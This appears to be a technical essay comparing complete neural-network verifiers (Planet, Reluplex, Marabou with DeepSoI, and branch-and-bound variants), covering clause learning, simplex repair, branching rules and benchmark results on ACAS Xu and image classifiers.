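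They also write that Planet "simply iterates" over the subproblems it has not yet pruned, which suggests a list like the one in Algorithm 1. MiniSat stores the current variable assignments in the order they were made, along with the clauses, but it keeps no list of subproblems.

The conflict between c and d shows how this works. The new clause is "c is active or d is active". MiniSat undoes its choices as far back as it can while the clause still forces a phase, so it keeps only "c inactive" and sets d to active. This is a back-jump, and it erases the choice of e, although e played no part in the conflict. At the same point, Algorithm 1 would have three subproblems waiting:

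- c active
- c inactive, e inactive
- c inactive, e active, d active

MiniSat stores none of them. Huang, in *The Effect of Restarts on the Efficiency of Clause Learning*, concludes that such solvers "do not perform branching anymore", because they never explicitly try the opposite value of a choice and may skip regions that contain solutions. The solver still loses no solutions, since the clauses exclude only impossible combinations and it can return to a region it skipped. The search is complete when the clauses contradict each other without any choices.

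MiniSat also restarts after a certain number of conflicts, dropping all its choices but keeping its scores and recorded clauses. In Debian's copy, the first restart comes after 100 conflicts and later intervals are multiples of that. Huang argues that restarts help because the solver made its early choices before it had seen the conflicts that now determine the scores. In tests on 251 industrial SAT problems, a solver with even the least effective of six restart policies solved 37 more problems than one without restarts. None of the problems were neural network queries, so the benefit to Planet could be smaller or larger.

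Algorithm 1 would lose all its progress if it deleted its list of open subproblems and restarted. Keeping the list would help little, because the new search usually splits on different ReLUs in a different order. A clause-learning solver keeps its progress in the learned clauses, which it can reuse after a restart. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) notes that keeping one clause from each run is enough to guarantee that the search eventually finishes.

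MiniSat deletes some recorded clauses because a large collection slows unit propagation. Debian's copy periodically removes about half of them, starting with the least active, but keeps those with two literals and those that forced a current assignment. Eén and Sörensson warn that removing clauses can enlarge the search, and in Planet it could also require solving some LPs again.

### Does Planet fit the scheme?

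Bunel and colleagues describe Planet's relaxation and phase splits correctly, and their account of how it reaches SAT is roughly right. They point out that Planet returns a counterexample only after every phase has a value, and that it has no heuristic search to end the run early. The LP objective steers solutions towards real network behaviour, but Planet uses the result to store phases and record clauses rather than to stop early.

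Bunel and colleagues mention conflict analysis only after describing the three settings, and they do not assign it to any of them.

Planet has several parts that could pass information between branches:

| Part of Planet | What passes between branches | Effect on other branches |
|---|---|---|
| Initial limits | nothing, since they belong to the whole query | none |
| Implied phases | clauses that propagation would mostly find again | small |
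| Stored feasible assignments | assignments known to have an LP solution | fewer LPs |
| Activity scores | which variables occur in conflicts | different splits |
| Clauses from feasible LPs | lists of ReLUs that cannot all be inactive | forced phases |
| Conflict clauses | impossible combinations of phases | forced phases and discarded subproblems |

Stored assignments discard nothing, though skipping an LP also means missing any clause it would have produced.

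A single conflict clause, such as "c is active or d is active", rules out only subproblems that the LP would also rule out, because the LP is infeasible whenever both ReLUs are inactive. The clause saves solving that LP and forces a phase earlier. MiniSat gains more by combining clauses. If it has recorded "c is active or e is active" and "c is active or e is inactive", it can infer that c is active. It can then discard any assignment in which c is inactive, even if the LP still has a solution while the phase of e is undecided. Planet therefore discards subproblems that their own relaxations could not rule out, which plain branch-and-bound cannot do.

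The middle reading, that Algorithm 1 would reproduce the verifier's run, is therefore false for Planet. It would be true of a simpler program that kept the triangle relaxation and the phase splits but had no recorded clauses, scores or restarts. The three settings describe that simpler program. The weak reading holds for Planet, as it does for every complete verifier.

The strong reading, about speed, is harder to judge because Ehlers did not test Planet with learning switched off. Planet spent most of its time solving LPs, but this does not show how many more it would have needed without the learned clauses. Some evidence suggests that learning helped less than the relaxation. For example, Gurobi, given Planet's linear constraints, was slightly faster than Planet on most of Ehlers's collision queries.

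Ehlers also tested Planet on the simplified digit classifier, which has 48 max-pooling units with 16 inputs each and 18 ReLUs. This gives 2^210 combinations of phases, although Ehlers prints 2^162. Planet took 107 seconds to prove that changing the pixels of one image of a 3 by up to 8% could not turn it into a 4. At 12%, it ran out of time after four hours. Ehlers reports that Planet was learning long conflict clauses, which exclude few assignments.

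The experiments by Bunel and colleagues do not isolate the effect of clause learning either. Their published code, oval-group's *PLNN verification*, runs the official version of Planet, so Planet's running times reflect the combined effect of the triangle relaxation and MiniSat's clause learning.

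## Reluplex: simplex pivoting and repair before splitting

In Planet, MiniSat chooses the ReLU phases, and an unmodified LP solver, GLPK, checks whether they are jointly feasible. Katz and colleagues also built on GLPK, but they modified it to handle ReLUs directly. Their verifier, Reluplex (short for "ReLU with Simplex"), keeps a value for every variable in the query. The initial values usually violate some constraints, and Reluplex repairs these violations one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after several repairs to that ReLU have failed.

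### How simplex corrects an assignment

The form of simplex used here looks for any point that meets a list of linear constraints, without minimising anything. It first turns each inequality into an equation and a bound. For example, x + y ≥ 2 becomes r = x + y with r ≥ 2. The algorithm then stores three things:

- the tableau, a list of equations that each express one variable in terms of others
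- a lower and an upper bound for every variable, which may be infinite
- the current assignment, which gives every variable a value

The variables on the left of the equations are called basic, and the others non-basic. All values start at 0, so the equations hold but some bounds may not. Every later step keeps the equations true and tries to bring the values within their bounds.

The Update rule changes a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. It cannot change a basic variable directly, because the equation determines that variable's value. The Pivot rule therefore swaps the basic variable with a non-basic one from the same equation. In the example, pivoting r with x gives x = r − y, which simplex also substitutes into the other equations. Update can then set r to 2, which makes x equal to 2. Pivot requires that x can move in the needed direction within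 its bounds. Correcting r may push other variables out of bounds, and simplex must then correct those too.

The Failure rule applies when a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable in its equation can be changed to bring it closer to them. Suppose r = x + y must reach 2, but x can be at most 1 and y at most 0.5. Then r can be at most 1.5. The equation and the bounds prove that no solution exists, regardless of the steps the algorithm took to reach them. With a suitable rule for choosing pivots, simplex always reaches either a solution or Failure.

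### The rules for ReLUs

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, a backward-facing one for its input z and a forward-facing one for its output x. The tableau connects z to the layer before and x to the layer after. A separate list records that x should equal max(z, 0), and the ordinary simplex rules take no account of it. Four new rules do:

| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
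| Backward update | the ReLU is violated, z is non-basic, x ≥ 0 | sets z to the value of x |
| Forward update | the ReLU is violated, x is non-basic | sets x to max(z, 0) |
| PivotForRelu | z or x is basic | makes it non-basic, so that an update can follow |
| ReluSplit | the bounds on z allow both signs | creates one case with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0 |

Reluplex reports SAT when every variable is within its bounds and every ReLU is correct.

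Katz and colleagues illustrate the rules on a network with one input v and two ReLUs, a = ReLU(p) and b = ReLU(q), where p = v and q = −v. The output is w = a + b. The query is whether w can lie between 0.5 and 1 when v lies between 0 and 1. The equations give w = |v|, which equals v for the inputs allowed here, although Katz and colleagues describe the output as always identical to the input.

Three extra variables, each with both bounds at 0, put the network into the tableau:

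e1 = p − v, e2 = q + v, e3 = w − a − b.

The only bound that the initial assignment breaks is w ≥ 0.5. Reluplex then proceeds as follows:

| Step | v | p | a | q | b | w | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | w is too low |
| Update w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e3 = 0.5 |
| Pivot e3 with a, set e3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a ≠ ReLU(p) |
| Backward update of p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e1 = 0.5 |
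| Pivot e1 with v, set e1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e2 = 0.5 |
| Pivot e2 with q, set e2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The input v = 0.5 satisfies the query. Reluplex found it with three pivots and one ReLU update, without splitting, even though neither ReLU's phase was fixed at the start.

In the tableau above, no equation or bound prevents a from falling below p. The linear part therefore lacks the condition x ≥ z, which is part of the loose relaxation that Bunel and colleagues attribute to Reluplex. Only the ReLU updates correct a value of a that is below p.

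### When repair fails

Reluplex corrects out-of-bounds variables before violated ReLUs. A ReLU update can push a variable out of bounds again, so the process may loop.

Bunel and colleagues show the first steps of such a run on the toy network, where a = ReLU(s), b = ReLU(−s) and y = −a − b. A counterexample needs y ≤ −5, and simplex meets this condition with a = 1 and b = 4. Reluplex then repairs b by setting its input to 4, and simplex moves x1 and x2 to −2 to match. The input of a is now −4, but a is still 1. Setting a to 0 would raise y to −4, violating y ≤ −5, and raising the input of a to 1 would break b again. Because the property holds, no sequence of repairs can succeed.

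To escape such loops, Reluplex counts the repairs and pivots it has made for each ReLU and splits on that ReLU when the count reaches 5. Katz and colleagues chose this limit by experiment. Any fixed limit guarantees that the algorithm stops, provided that the simplex steps do, because at worst Reluplex splits on every ReLU, which leaves ordinary LPs.

Reluplex also uses the tableau to tighten bounds. It computes a lower bound for a basic variable from that variable's equation, by setting the variables with positive coefficients to their lower bounds and those with negative coefficients to their upper bounds. Swapping the lower and upper bounds gives an upper bound. These derived bounds don't depend on the current assignment, and they can settle a ReLU's phase without a split.

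In the toy network, write p for the input of a and q for the input of b. Suppose Reluplex has split on a and is examining the active case, so p ≥ 0. The tableau may contain

p = x1 + x2, q = −x1 − x2.

Since each input is at least −2, the second equation gives q ≤ 4, which leaves b open. If Reluplex pivots p with x1, the equations become

x1 = p − x2, q = −p.

Now the second equation gives q ≤ 0, so b is inactive, y is at least −4, and the case is closed. The case where a is inactive closes immediately, because a = 0 and b ≤ 4. The search ends after three nodes. If Reluplex does not make that pivot in time, it also has to split on b and needs five nodes. The loose relaxation gave the same counts earlier, with and without recomputed limits.

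Simplex implementations often tighten bounds sparingly because doing so adds computation. Reluplex tightened the bounds of the newly basic variable after every pivot, and those of all basic variables once every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

Derived bounds can also contradict each other, with a variable's lower bound above its upper bound. Reluplex then undoes the last split, and sometimes earlier ones too. In an example from Katz and colleagues with eight nested splits, the contradiction follows from split 5 but is found only after split 8, so Reluplex can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 at once. Katz and colleagues describe this back-jumping as a particular case of conflict analysis. Unlike Planet's conflict analysis, the version they describe records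 no clauses. They list more advanced conflict analysis as future work.

A large query can take millions of pivots, so Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic instead of the exact fractions that SMT solvers normally use. Every 5,000 pivots it measures the accumulated rounding error, and if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶ it rebuilds the current tableau from the original one. Most of the experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

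### Results on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi on eight queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each:

| Solver | Queries solved | Times (s) |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSAT | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |

All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison tested how fast each program found a counterexample, not how well it proved properties. This suits a method based on repair. The encoding also put Gurobi at a disadvantage because it used the same very large constant M for every ReLU. Unless presolve tightens it, such an M leaves the relaxation with almost no upper limit on an unstable ReLU's output. According to its logs, Gurobi was fast whenever it could avoid branching and timed out whenever it could not, as expected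 from such a weak relaxation. Tjeng and colleagues' results with separate limits for each ReLU suggest that a better encoding would have narrowed the gap.

The main experiments covered ten properties. The table gives five of the results. Depth means the largest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks:

| Property | Networks | Answer | Time (s) | Splits | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
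| 1: score stays below a threshold for a distant, slow intruder | 41 | UNSAT | 394,517 | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| 3: no "clear of conflict" for an intruder ahead and approaching | 42 | UNSAT | 28,156 | 52,080 | 22 |
| 4: the same for an intruder ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | UNSAT | 12,475 | 23,940 | 21 |
| 6: "clear of conflict" for an intruder far away | 1 | UNSAT | 180,288 | 548,496 | 50 |
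| 8: "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after a "weak left" | 1 | SAT | 40,102 | 116,697 | 69 |

Reluplex timed out on four more networks for property 1 and on the only network tested for property 7. Simulations had already suggested a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the counterexample to property 8 confirmed it.

The search never came close to splitting on all 300 ReLUs. For property 1 it made about 37,000 splits per network, while a complete tree of depth 47 would contain about 10¹⁴. Reluplex therefore avoided most of the tree, but the figures do not separate the effects of repair, derived bounds and back-jumping. The results were a large advance in 2017, but ReluVal and exact star sets, which use no repair, overtook them within a few years.

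### Local search or bounding?

Bunel and colleagues map the two ways Reluplex's loop can end onto the two bounds in Algorithm 1. If simplex reaches Failure, the relaxation is infeasible, which counts as a positive lower bound, so Reluplex can discard the subproblem. If every variable is within its bounds and every ReLU constraint holds, Reluplex has found a counterexample, which counts as an upper bound that stops the search.

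A NIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper by Bunel and colleagues doubted that Reluplex fits naturally into branch-and-bound. The reviewer wrote that a solver that keeps a complete assignment and changes values to satisfy more and more constraints is a local search solver, which is a separate class from branch-and-bound. The distinction matters because local search normally cannot prove that a problem has no solution. After Bunel and colleagues responded to the reviews, the reviewer thanked them for "the clarifications" and suggested adding some of them to the main paper.

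In the published paper, Bunel and colleagues describe repairing ReLUs as a heuristic "equivalent to the search for an upper bound lower than 0", and add that "no guarantees can be given" for it.

This answer works for the ReLU updates because they are local search when taken alone, and Algorithm 1 explicitly allows a heuristic in compute_UB. The objection is weaker against the simplex steps. They also correct a complete assignment bit by bit, but they can prove that no solution exists, because Failure depends only on the equations and the bounds. Reluplex can also finish without branching, as it did in the worked example. This corresponds to a branch-and-bound tree with one node, which is not a problem once the algorithm bounds the original query before splitting it.

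The two bounds are harder to separate. Algorithm 1 computes them with two functions, while Reluplex uses the same pivots for both. Once simplex has found a point that meets all the linear constraints, further repairs alone cannot lead to Failure, because that point still exists. Bounds derived from the tableau cannot rule the point out either, since they follow from constraints it already meets. But a derived bound can settle a ReLU's phase, and the phase adds a constraint that simplex did not have before. A search for a counterexample can therefore end in a proof that the subproblem contains none, as in the active case of the toy network.

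That case also appears to break the rule that a subproblem must always get the same bound, because Reluplex closed it with one choice of basic variables and would have split it with another. The unified scheme can accommodate this if the choice results only from pivots made in the subproblem and its ancestors. No information then passes between branches, and two unconnected computers could still take one half of the tree each. The subproblem inherits its tableau from its parent, as subproblems in other verifiers inherit limits. On this view, pivoting and repair are one way to implement bounding, and the scheme needs no extra component, although its division into two separate functions describes Reluplex poorly.

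Back-jumping does depart from Algorithm 1. In the example with eight splits, Algorithm 1 would still have the untried halves of splits 6, 7 and 8 on its list and would have to bound each of them. Reluplex discards all three because of a contradiction found in a different branch. The middle reading, about a verifier's actual run, therefore fails for Reluplex too. The mismatch is smaller than for Planet, because back-jumping removes only subproblems inside a part that Reluplex has already shown to be empty, and it adds no rule that applies to the rest of the search.

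### From repair to a cost function

The developers of Marabou, Reluplex's successor, later replaced the repair procedure. In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, including Reluplex designers Katz and Barrett, point out that a ReLU update ignores the linear constraints, so Reluplex may alternate between updates and simplex corrections until a split breaks the cycle. Their alternative, DeepSoI, adds up the errors of all the ReLUs and reduces the total while staying within the relaxation. They also accept the view of Bunel and colleagues that complete verifiers differ mainly in how they bound and branch.

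For a ReLU with input z and output x, DeepSoI defines the error as

min(x − z, x).

The first term is the error if the ReLU is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. Inside the triangle relaxation, neither term is negative, and their minimum is zero exactly when the ReLU constraint holds. The sum of these minima over all ReLUs is the sum of infeasibilities, so a point where it is zero is a counterexample.

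An LP solver can't minimise this sum directly because of the minimum inside each term. DeepSoI therefore picks one of the two terms for every ReLU, which gives a linear cost, and minimises that with an LP. It then switches the term for one randomly chosen ReLU and solves again. If the new cost c′ is no higher than the old cost c, it accepts the switch. Otherwise it accepts with probability

exp(−β(c′ − c)),

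where β was 10 in the experiments. Accepting a worse choice now and then helps the search escape from local minima. After a set number of rejections, normally two, DeepSoI gives up and the verifier splits.

The earlier property a − b − s > −0.01 has no counterexample in the toy network. At the relaxation's false point s = 0, a = 0, b = 2, the error of a is 0 and that of b is 2. All four choices of terms have a minimum cost of 0.01, so none reaches zero. DeepSoI could conclude UNSAT after trying all four, but with n ReLUs there are 2^n choices, so in practice it relies on splitting for such proofs.

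DeepSoI also helps choose which ReLU to split on. Each time it switches the term for a ReLU, it updates a running average of the resulting change in minimum cost, giving recent changes more weight. The verifier then splits on the ReLU with the largest average, instead of using Reluplex's rule of splitting on ReLUs that needed frequent repair. If the averages persist from one branch to the next, they let branches share a little information about which ReLUs are useful.

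Wu and colleagues tested several procedures on 990 queries about image classifiers and a network for guiding taxiing aircraft, with one processor thread and one hour per query:

| Work done at each subproblem | Branching rule | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex repair, as implemented in Marabou | not specified | 263 |
| one LP, no repair | most bounds tightened, by estimate | 463 |
| DeepSoI | most bounds tightened, by estimate | 711 |
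| DeepSoI | largest effect on the cost | 730 |
| MILP solved by Gurobi | Gurobi's own | 673 |

The method in the second row is close to plain branch-and-bound, and it solved 200 more queries than Reluplex without attempting any repairs. Some of that difference may come from the LP solver, because this method used Gurobi while Reluplex presumably ran on Marabou's own simplex code. The result still suggests that the original repairs helped little on these networks.

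The second and third rows make a better comparison, since they have the same branching rule, relaxation and initial limits. Adding DeepSoI alone solved 248 more queries. Much of its benefit was on satisfiable queries, where a good search for counterexamples can end the run early. In terms of Algorithm 1, DeepSoI improves compute_UB, so comparing verifiers only by their relaxations and branching rules would miss this improvement.

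DeepSoI can also help on UNSAT queries, for the reason that made Reluplex hard to divide into two functions. In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues used Marabou's simplex engine, which keeps the bounds it derives, and fixed the order in which the verifier split ReLUs. They varied the number of rejections allowed before a split and looked at UNSAT queries that every setting had solved:

| Rejections before a split | Mean subproblems | Mean time (s) |
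|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,948 | 97.8 |
| 2 | 12,712 | 129.0 |
| 3 | 6,122 | 83.6 |
| 4 | 5,586 | 108.1 |
| 5 | 6,404 | 137.0 |
| 6 | 8,948 | 187.8 |

With four rejections the tree was less than half as large as with one, even though there was no counterexample to find. Wu and colleagues attribute this to bounds that simplex derived during the search. Bound propagation had already run on each subproblem, so it had evidently missed some of these bounds. The increase in tree size beyond four rejections is unexplained. The paper also reports 95 queries, although no setting proved more than 91.

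### What remains in Marabou 2.0

The first Marabou was a new implementation of Reluplex. By *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), DeepSoI had replaced Reluplex as the default procedure at each subproblem. Bound propagation now runs whenever the search reaches a new subproblem and handles much of what Reluplex left to the tableau. Marabou can still solve the LPs with its own simplex solver, or it can call an external one such as Gurobi. The default search no longer uses ReLU updates or PivotForRelu, but it continues to look for a counterexample before splitting.

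The simplex engine has also changed. During preprocessing, Marabou 2.0 adds an equation for each piece of an activation function. For a ReLU, these include the condition x ≥ z that was missing from the original tableau. A split then only changes the bounds of existing variables, so the solver does not have to add equations and rebuild the tableau. Wu and colleagues estimate that this more than halved the running time of simplex. Marabou 2.0 was at least ten times faster than an early version on 263 of 745 queries, though this speedup reflects all the changes together.

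Earlier versions of Marabou saved the whole tableau at each split and restored it on backtracking, so both halves of a split began from the same basis. Marabou 2.0 restores the bounds but no longer saves the tableau, and the next branch presumably starts from whatever basis the last one left. Derived bounds depend on the basis, so the pivots made in one branch could affect whether the next needs another split. Restarting an LP from an earlier solution could therefore change the search tree, though the effect is probably small and never makes a bound invalid.

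Marabou 2.0 can also write a proof when the answer is UNSAT. The proof is a tree of splits in which each leaf contains multipliers that show its LP is infeasible. A node may also list bounds derived using ReLUs, each with a justification, and only the node's descendants may use them. Under the weak reading, every verifier has a branch-and-bound proof of this kind, and Marabou writes it in a form that a separate program can check. Marabou produced such proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The built-in checker confirmed over 99.99% of the leaves, and an SMT solver confirmed the rest. In 2024 this proof mode did not yet work with all of Marabou's features, and the developers were still adding full clause learning to the search.

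## Do the three settings explain the differences in speed?

According to the strong reading, the bounding method, the branching rule and the search order account for most of the difference in speed between verifiers. For a search like Algorithm 1, the running time is roughly

T = N × t,

where N is the number of subproblems and t is the average time the verifier spends on each. On an UNSAT query, the bounding method and the branching rule determine N. If a counterexample exists, the search order matters too. The bounding method also affects t, but so do the LP solver, the programming language and the hardware, and none of these is among the three settings.

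The best evidence would come from experiments that change one setting and nothing else. Most published comparisons are between whole programs, so several things change at once.

### Speed on ACAS Xu

Bunel and colleagues tested verifiers on 188 ACAS Xu properties, allowing each program one processor core, 20 GB of memory and two hours per property. Three of the verifiers were their own. All three use the triangle relaxation, recompute every limit inside the network by LP after each split, take the subproblem with the lowest bound next, and look for counterexamples by random sampling. They differ only in how they split:

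- BaB halves the longest side of the input box.
- BaBSB halves the side with the best estimated effect on the lower bound.
- reluBaB splits on the first undecided ReLU in the earliest layer that has one.

The existing programs were Reluplex and Planet. Bunel and colleagues also wrote MIPplanet, which gives Gurobi the MILP encoding with bounds computed from the triangle relaxation.

Reluplex did best among the methods not designed as branch-and-bound, settling 79.26% of the properties (149) in two hours. BaBSB settled 98.40% (185) within one hour and reached Reluplex's success rate about 100 times faster.

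BaB and BaBSB give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their branching rule. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB's rule reduced the number of subproblems about tenfold, while the time per subproblem hardly changed. reluBaB, which splits on phases instead of inputs, performed about as well as BaB, so that choice mattered much less.

Bunel and colleagues also measured the time per subproblem on that subset. The right-hand column shows how many subproblems each verifier could examine in two hours at that rate.

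| Verifier | Time per subproblem (s) | Subproblems in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| BaB | 2.11 | 3,400 |
| BaBSB | 1.81 | 4,000 |
| reluBaB | 1.69 | 4,300 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 | 24,000 |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 | 420,000 |
| Planet | 0.0015 | 4,800,000 |

BaBSB took about 1,200 times as long as Planet on each subproblem and still settled more properties. If these rates are typical of all 188 properties, BaBSB must also have needed several hundred times fewer subproblems than Reluplex to reach the same success rate. So on these networks, a smaller tree helped far more than faster steps, as the strong reading predicts.

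### What else differed between the programs

The comparison between reluBaB and Planet is supposed to isolate the bounding method, because Bunel and colleagues write that the two share a relaxation and a branching strategy. They attribute reluBaB's much better results to its recomputed limits, and a separate measurement makes this plausible. They shrank an input box around the network's minimum and computed the lower bound at each size, with and without recomputing the limits. Recomputing gave higher bounds, especially on the deeper ACAS Xu network.

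The methods differed in more than their limits. MiniSat chooses Planet's splits by activity score, learns clauses and restarts, while reluBaB works through the layers. Planet and Reluplex solve their LPs with GLPK and all the other methods use Gurobi, a difference that Bunel and colleagues ask readers to keep in mind. But the programming languages probably favored Planet and Reluplex, which are written in C++, over the new verifiers, which are written in Python. Nobody ran Planet or Reluplex with conflict analysis switched off, so the experiment can't show whether conflict analysis helped, or by how much.

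Planet settled none of the satisfiable ACAS Xu properties, while the new verifiers settled most of them very quickly. Planet returns a counterexample only after it has fixed every phase, whereas reluBaB may find one earlier by sampling. Some of the speed gap between the two therefore comes from compute_UB rather than from the quality of the lower bounds.

An appendix to the same article contains a better test of bounding. Bunel and colleagues ran Gurobi on the same MILP encoding, with the same code, using limits from either interval arithmetic or the triangle relaxation. Gurobi was much slower on ACAS Xu with the interval limits than with the triangle limits. The symmetric encoding, which uses one constant M for both limits, also did worse than the version with separate limits.

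### Other networks, other winners

The ranking changed on CollisionDetection, a set of 500 queries that Ehlers had used to test Planet. The network predicts whether two vehicles will collide and is much shallower than the ACAS Xu networks. Most verifiers settled nearly all the queries within about ten seconds. Planet, Reluplex and the MILP method were extremely fast, while reluBaB was much slower than the rest because it recomputes every limit, which takes more time than it saves when the original limits are already good enough.

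The invalid counterexamples that worried a NIPS reviewer in 2018 also occurred on this data set. They came from BlackBox, a baseline that passes the ReLU constraints directly to Gurobi. The reviewer called an error rate above 10% "unheard of" and wondered whether the problem affected other findings. To test whether rounding caused the errors, the reviewer suggested requiring an output of at most −0.001 instead of zero.

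According to one figure caption in the 2020 article, BlackBox returned several incorrect counterexamples, but according to the appendix it handled every query correctly. The appendix instead reports false counterexamples from the MILP variants that only look for a feasible point. These variants stop at any solution with an output of zero, and the large constants in the encoding can make such a solution slightly wrong. Minimising the output and stopping only at a negative value avoids this. Bunel and colleagues count an invalid counterexample as a failure, so the CollisionDetection results reflect accuracy as well as speed. They saw no such errors on ACAS Xu, so the main result does not depend on which account of BlackBox is correct.

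Two convolutional digit classifiers were a harder test of scale. The larger has 4,804 ReLUs and takes several seconds per LP, while the smaller has 1,226 and takes 0.17 seconds. Bunel and colleagues first selected properties easy enough for MIPplanet to settle within 100 seconds, and gave the other verifiers the same limit. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB settled none of them. A verifier can solve fewer than 600 full LPs on the smaller network in 100 seconds. Since reluBaB solves two for every undecided ReLU, it may have finished only a few subproblems, or none.

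BaBSR, another of their verifiers, did much better. It scores every undecided ReLU in one backward pass and splits on the one with the largest estimated gain. It computes the limits without LPs and solves only one LP per subproblem. On 1,000 properties of the larger network, with an hour allowed for each, BaBSR clearly beat MIPplanet. On 1,200 properties of the smaller network, it was faster on the easy properties but slightly behind on the hardest.

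This comparison is better controlled than most, because both verifiers started from the same limits and used Gurobi, so they differed mainly in the search. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits. An hour is enough to solve about 21,000 LPs on the smaller network but at most 1,800 on the larger, so the search on the larger network would seldom reach that many splits.

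MIPplanet won outright on TwinStream, a set of 81 artificial networks. Each consists of two identical copies of a random network whose outputs are subtracted, plus a positive constant. The output always equals that constant, so every property holds. A verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately loses track of the fact that the copies agree. Take

a1 = ReLU(s), a2 = ReLU(s), output = a1 − a2 + 1,

with s between −4 and 4. The triangle relaxation allows s = 0, a1 = 0 and a2 = 2, which gives an output of −1. If the verifier makes a1 active and recomputes the limits, a2 becomes active too and the output is 1. If it keeps the old limits, it has to split on a2 as well.

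The methods that split the input box did worst on TwinStream. Among the phase-splitting methods, reluBaB spent too long recomputing limits, and BaBSR's scores were misleading because they treat ReLUs as independent. A compromise called BaBSRL, which recomputes one layer's limits by LP, was faster than both. MIPplanet was faster still, possibly because Gurobi's cuts can link the two copies in each TwinStream network, but Bunel and colleagues did not test this.

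These reversals are compatible with the strong reading, since the best combination of settings can vary from network to network, but they make the ACAS Xu result less general. In particular, tighter bounds help only when the verifier can compute them quickly enough.

### One set of constraints, three solvers

Ehlers had already run an experiment that separates the relaxation from the rest of the program. The 500 collision queries came from searching around each of 100 examples for the largest input change that leaves the network's answer unchanged. Ehlers ran Planet, Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices on these queries with a one-hour limit. Gurobi and Yices were too slow to be practical.

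Ehlers then added Planet's linear constraints to the problems given to Gurobi and Yices, and both became much faster. Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was slightly faster on most queries, even counting the time Planet's code needed to compute the constraints.

Only the constraints changed between runs of each of these two solvers, so the improvement is good evidence that the bounding method matters. It also shows that Planet's relaxation helps even without Planet's search. With this relaxation, Gurobi's general-purpose search matched a specialised one.

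Clause learning could have saved Planet many LPs without making up for its slower LP solver. Ehlers points out that Gurobi is a highly optimised commercial product, while Planet relies on the slower GLPK and spends most of its time solving LPs. Gurobi also has cuts, presolve and probably some conflict analysis of its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning. Yices is no better as a control, because it uses exact arithmetic. The network is also small, with six inputs and a layer of max-pooling units followed by a hidden layer of 19 ReLUs, so learned clauses have less room to help than they would in a large network.

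### Changing only the branching rule

More recent work comes closer to changing one setting at a time. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a new branching rule in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. The team includes developers of both verifiers, so neither was reimplemented by outsiders.

α,β-CROWN usually uses filtered smart branching (FSB), which shortlists ReLUs by BaBSR's score, simulates a split on each, and chooses the one that improves the bounds most. Lookahead branching simulates a further split inside each half before choosing. This takes longer, so the verifier uses it only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems, and then returns to its usual rule.

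In Marabou, the score depends on how many other ReLUs the simulated split settles. If it settles p of them on one side and q on the other, the score is

pq / (p + q + 1).

A split that settles nine in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that settles five in each scores about 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because a verifier has to finish both halves.

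On six image classifiers, lookahead, which changed only the branching rule, raised the number of queries that α,β-CROWN settled from 617 to 619 out of 1,072. On UNSAT queries that needed splitting, it cut the mean time by 8% to 22%, depending on the network. These gains are small compared with the tenfold reduction that BaBSB achieved over BaB, presumably because FSB was already a better starting rule than halving the longest side.

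The results in Marabou varied more. Out of 2,355 queries, the number settled rose from 1,192 to 1,228 when the normal rule was BaBSR's, and from 1,174 to 1,201 when it was Marabou's own, which is based on the DeepSoI cost. Nearly half of the first increase came from a benchmark whose properties concern patterns of active ReLUs, where the number rose from 30 to 47. That number changed erratically when Davis and colleagues varied a depth setting. The verifier settled 36 queries at 4, 47 at 5, 36 at both 6 and 8, and 45 at 10, so a difference of ten queries on this benchmark may mean little.

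Marabou also used the simulations to tighten bounds. Suppose a ReLU's input is at least 0.2 if another ReLU is active and at least 0.5 if that other ReLU is inactive. The input is then at least 0.2 in either case, so the first ReLU is active. This improves bounding, so the Marabou experiment changed two settings together.

Davis and colleagues switched this step off in one run. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, Marabou settled 80 queries with or without it:

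| Configuration | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|
| BaBSR's rule | 127.1 |
| Lookahead with tighter limits | 114.9 |
| Lookahead without tighter limits | 147.6 |

Lookahead branching alone was slower than the rule it replaced, so the improvement on this benchmark came from the extra bounding. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) extends the idea in both verifiers and reports proving up to 34% more properties. However, its method adds learned facts to the search and is no longer a test of branching.

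### Changing only the search order

Bunel and colleagues wrote little about search order. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* that this was a missed opportunity. Their verifier, ABONN, uses the same bounding method and branching rule as a breadth-first baseline and differs only in the order in which it explores the tree.

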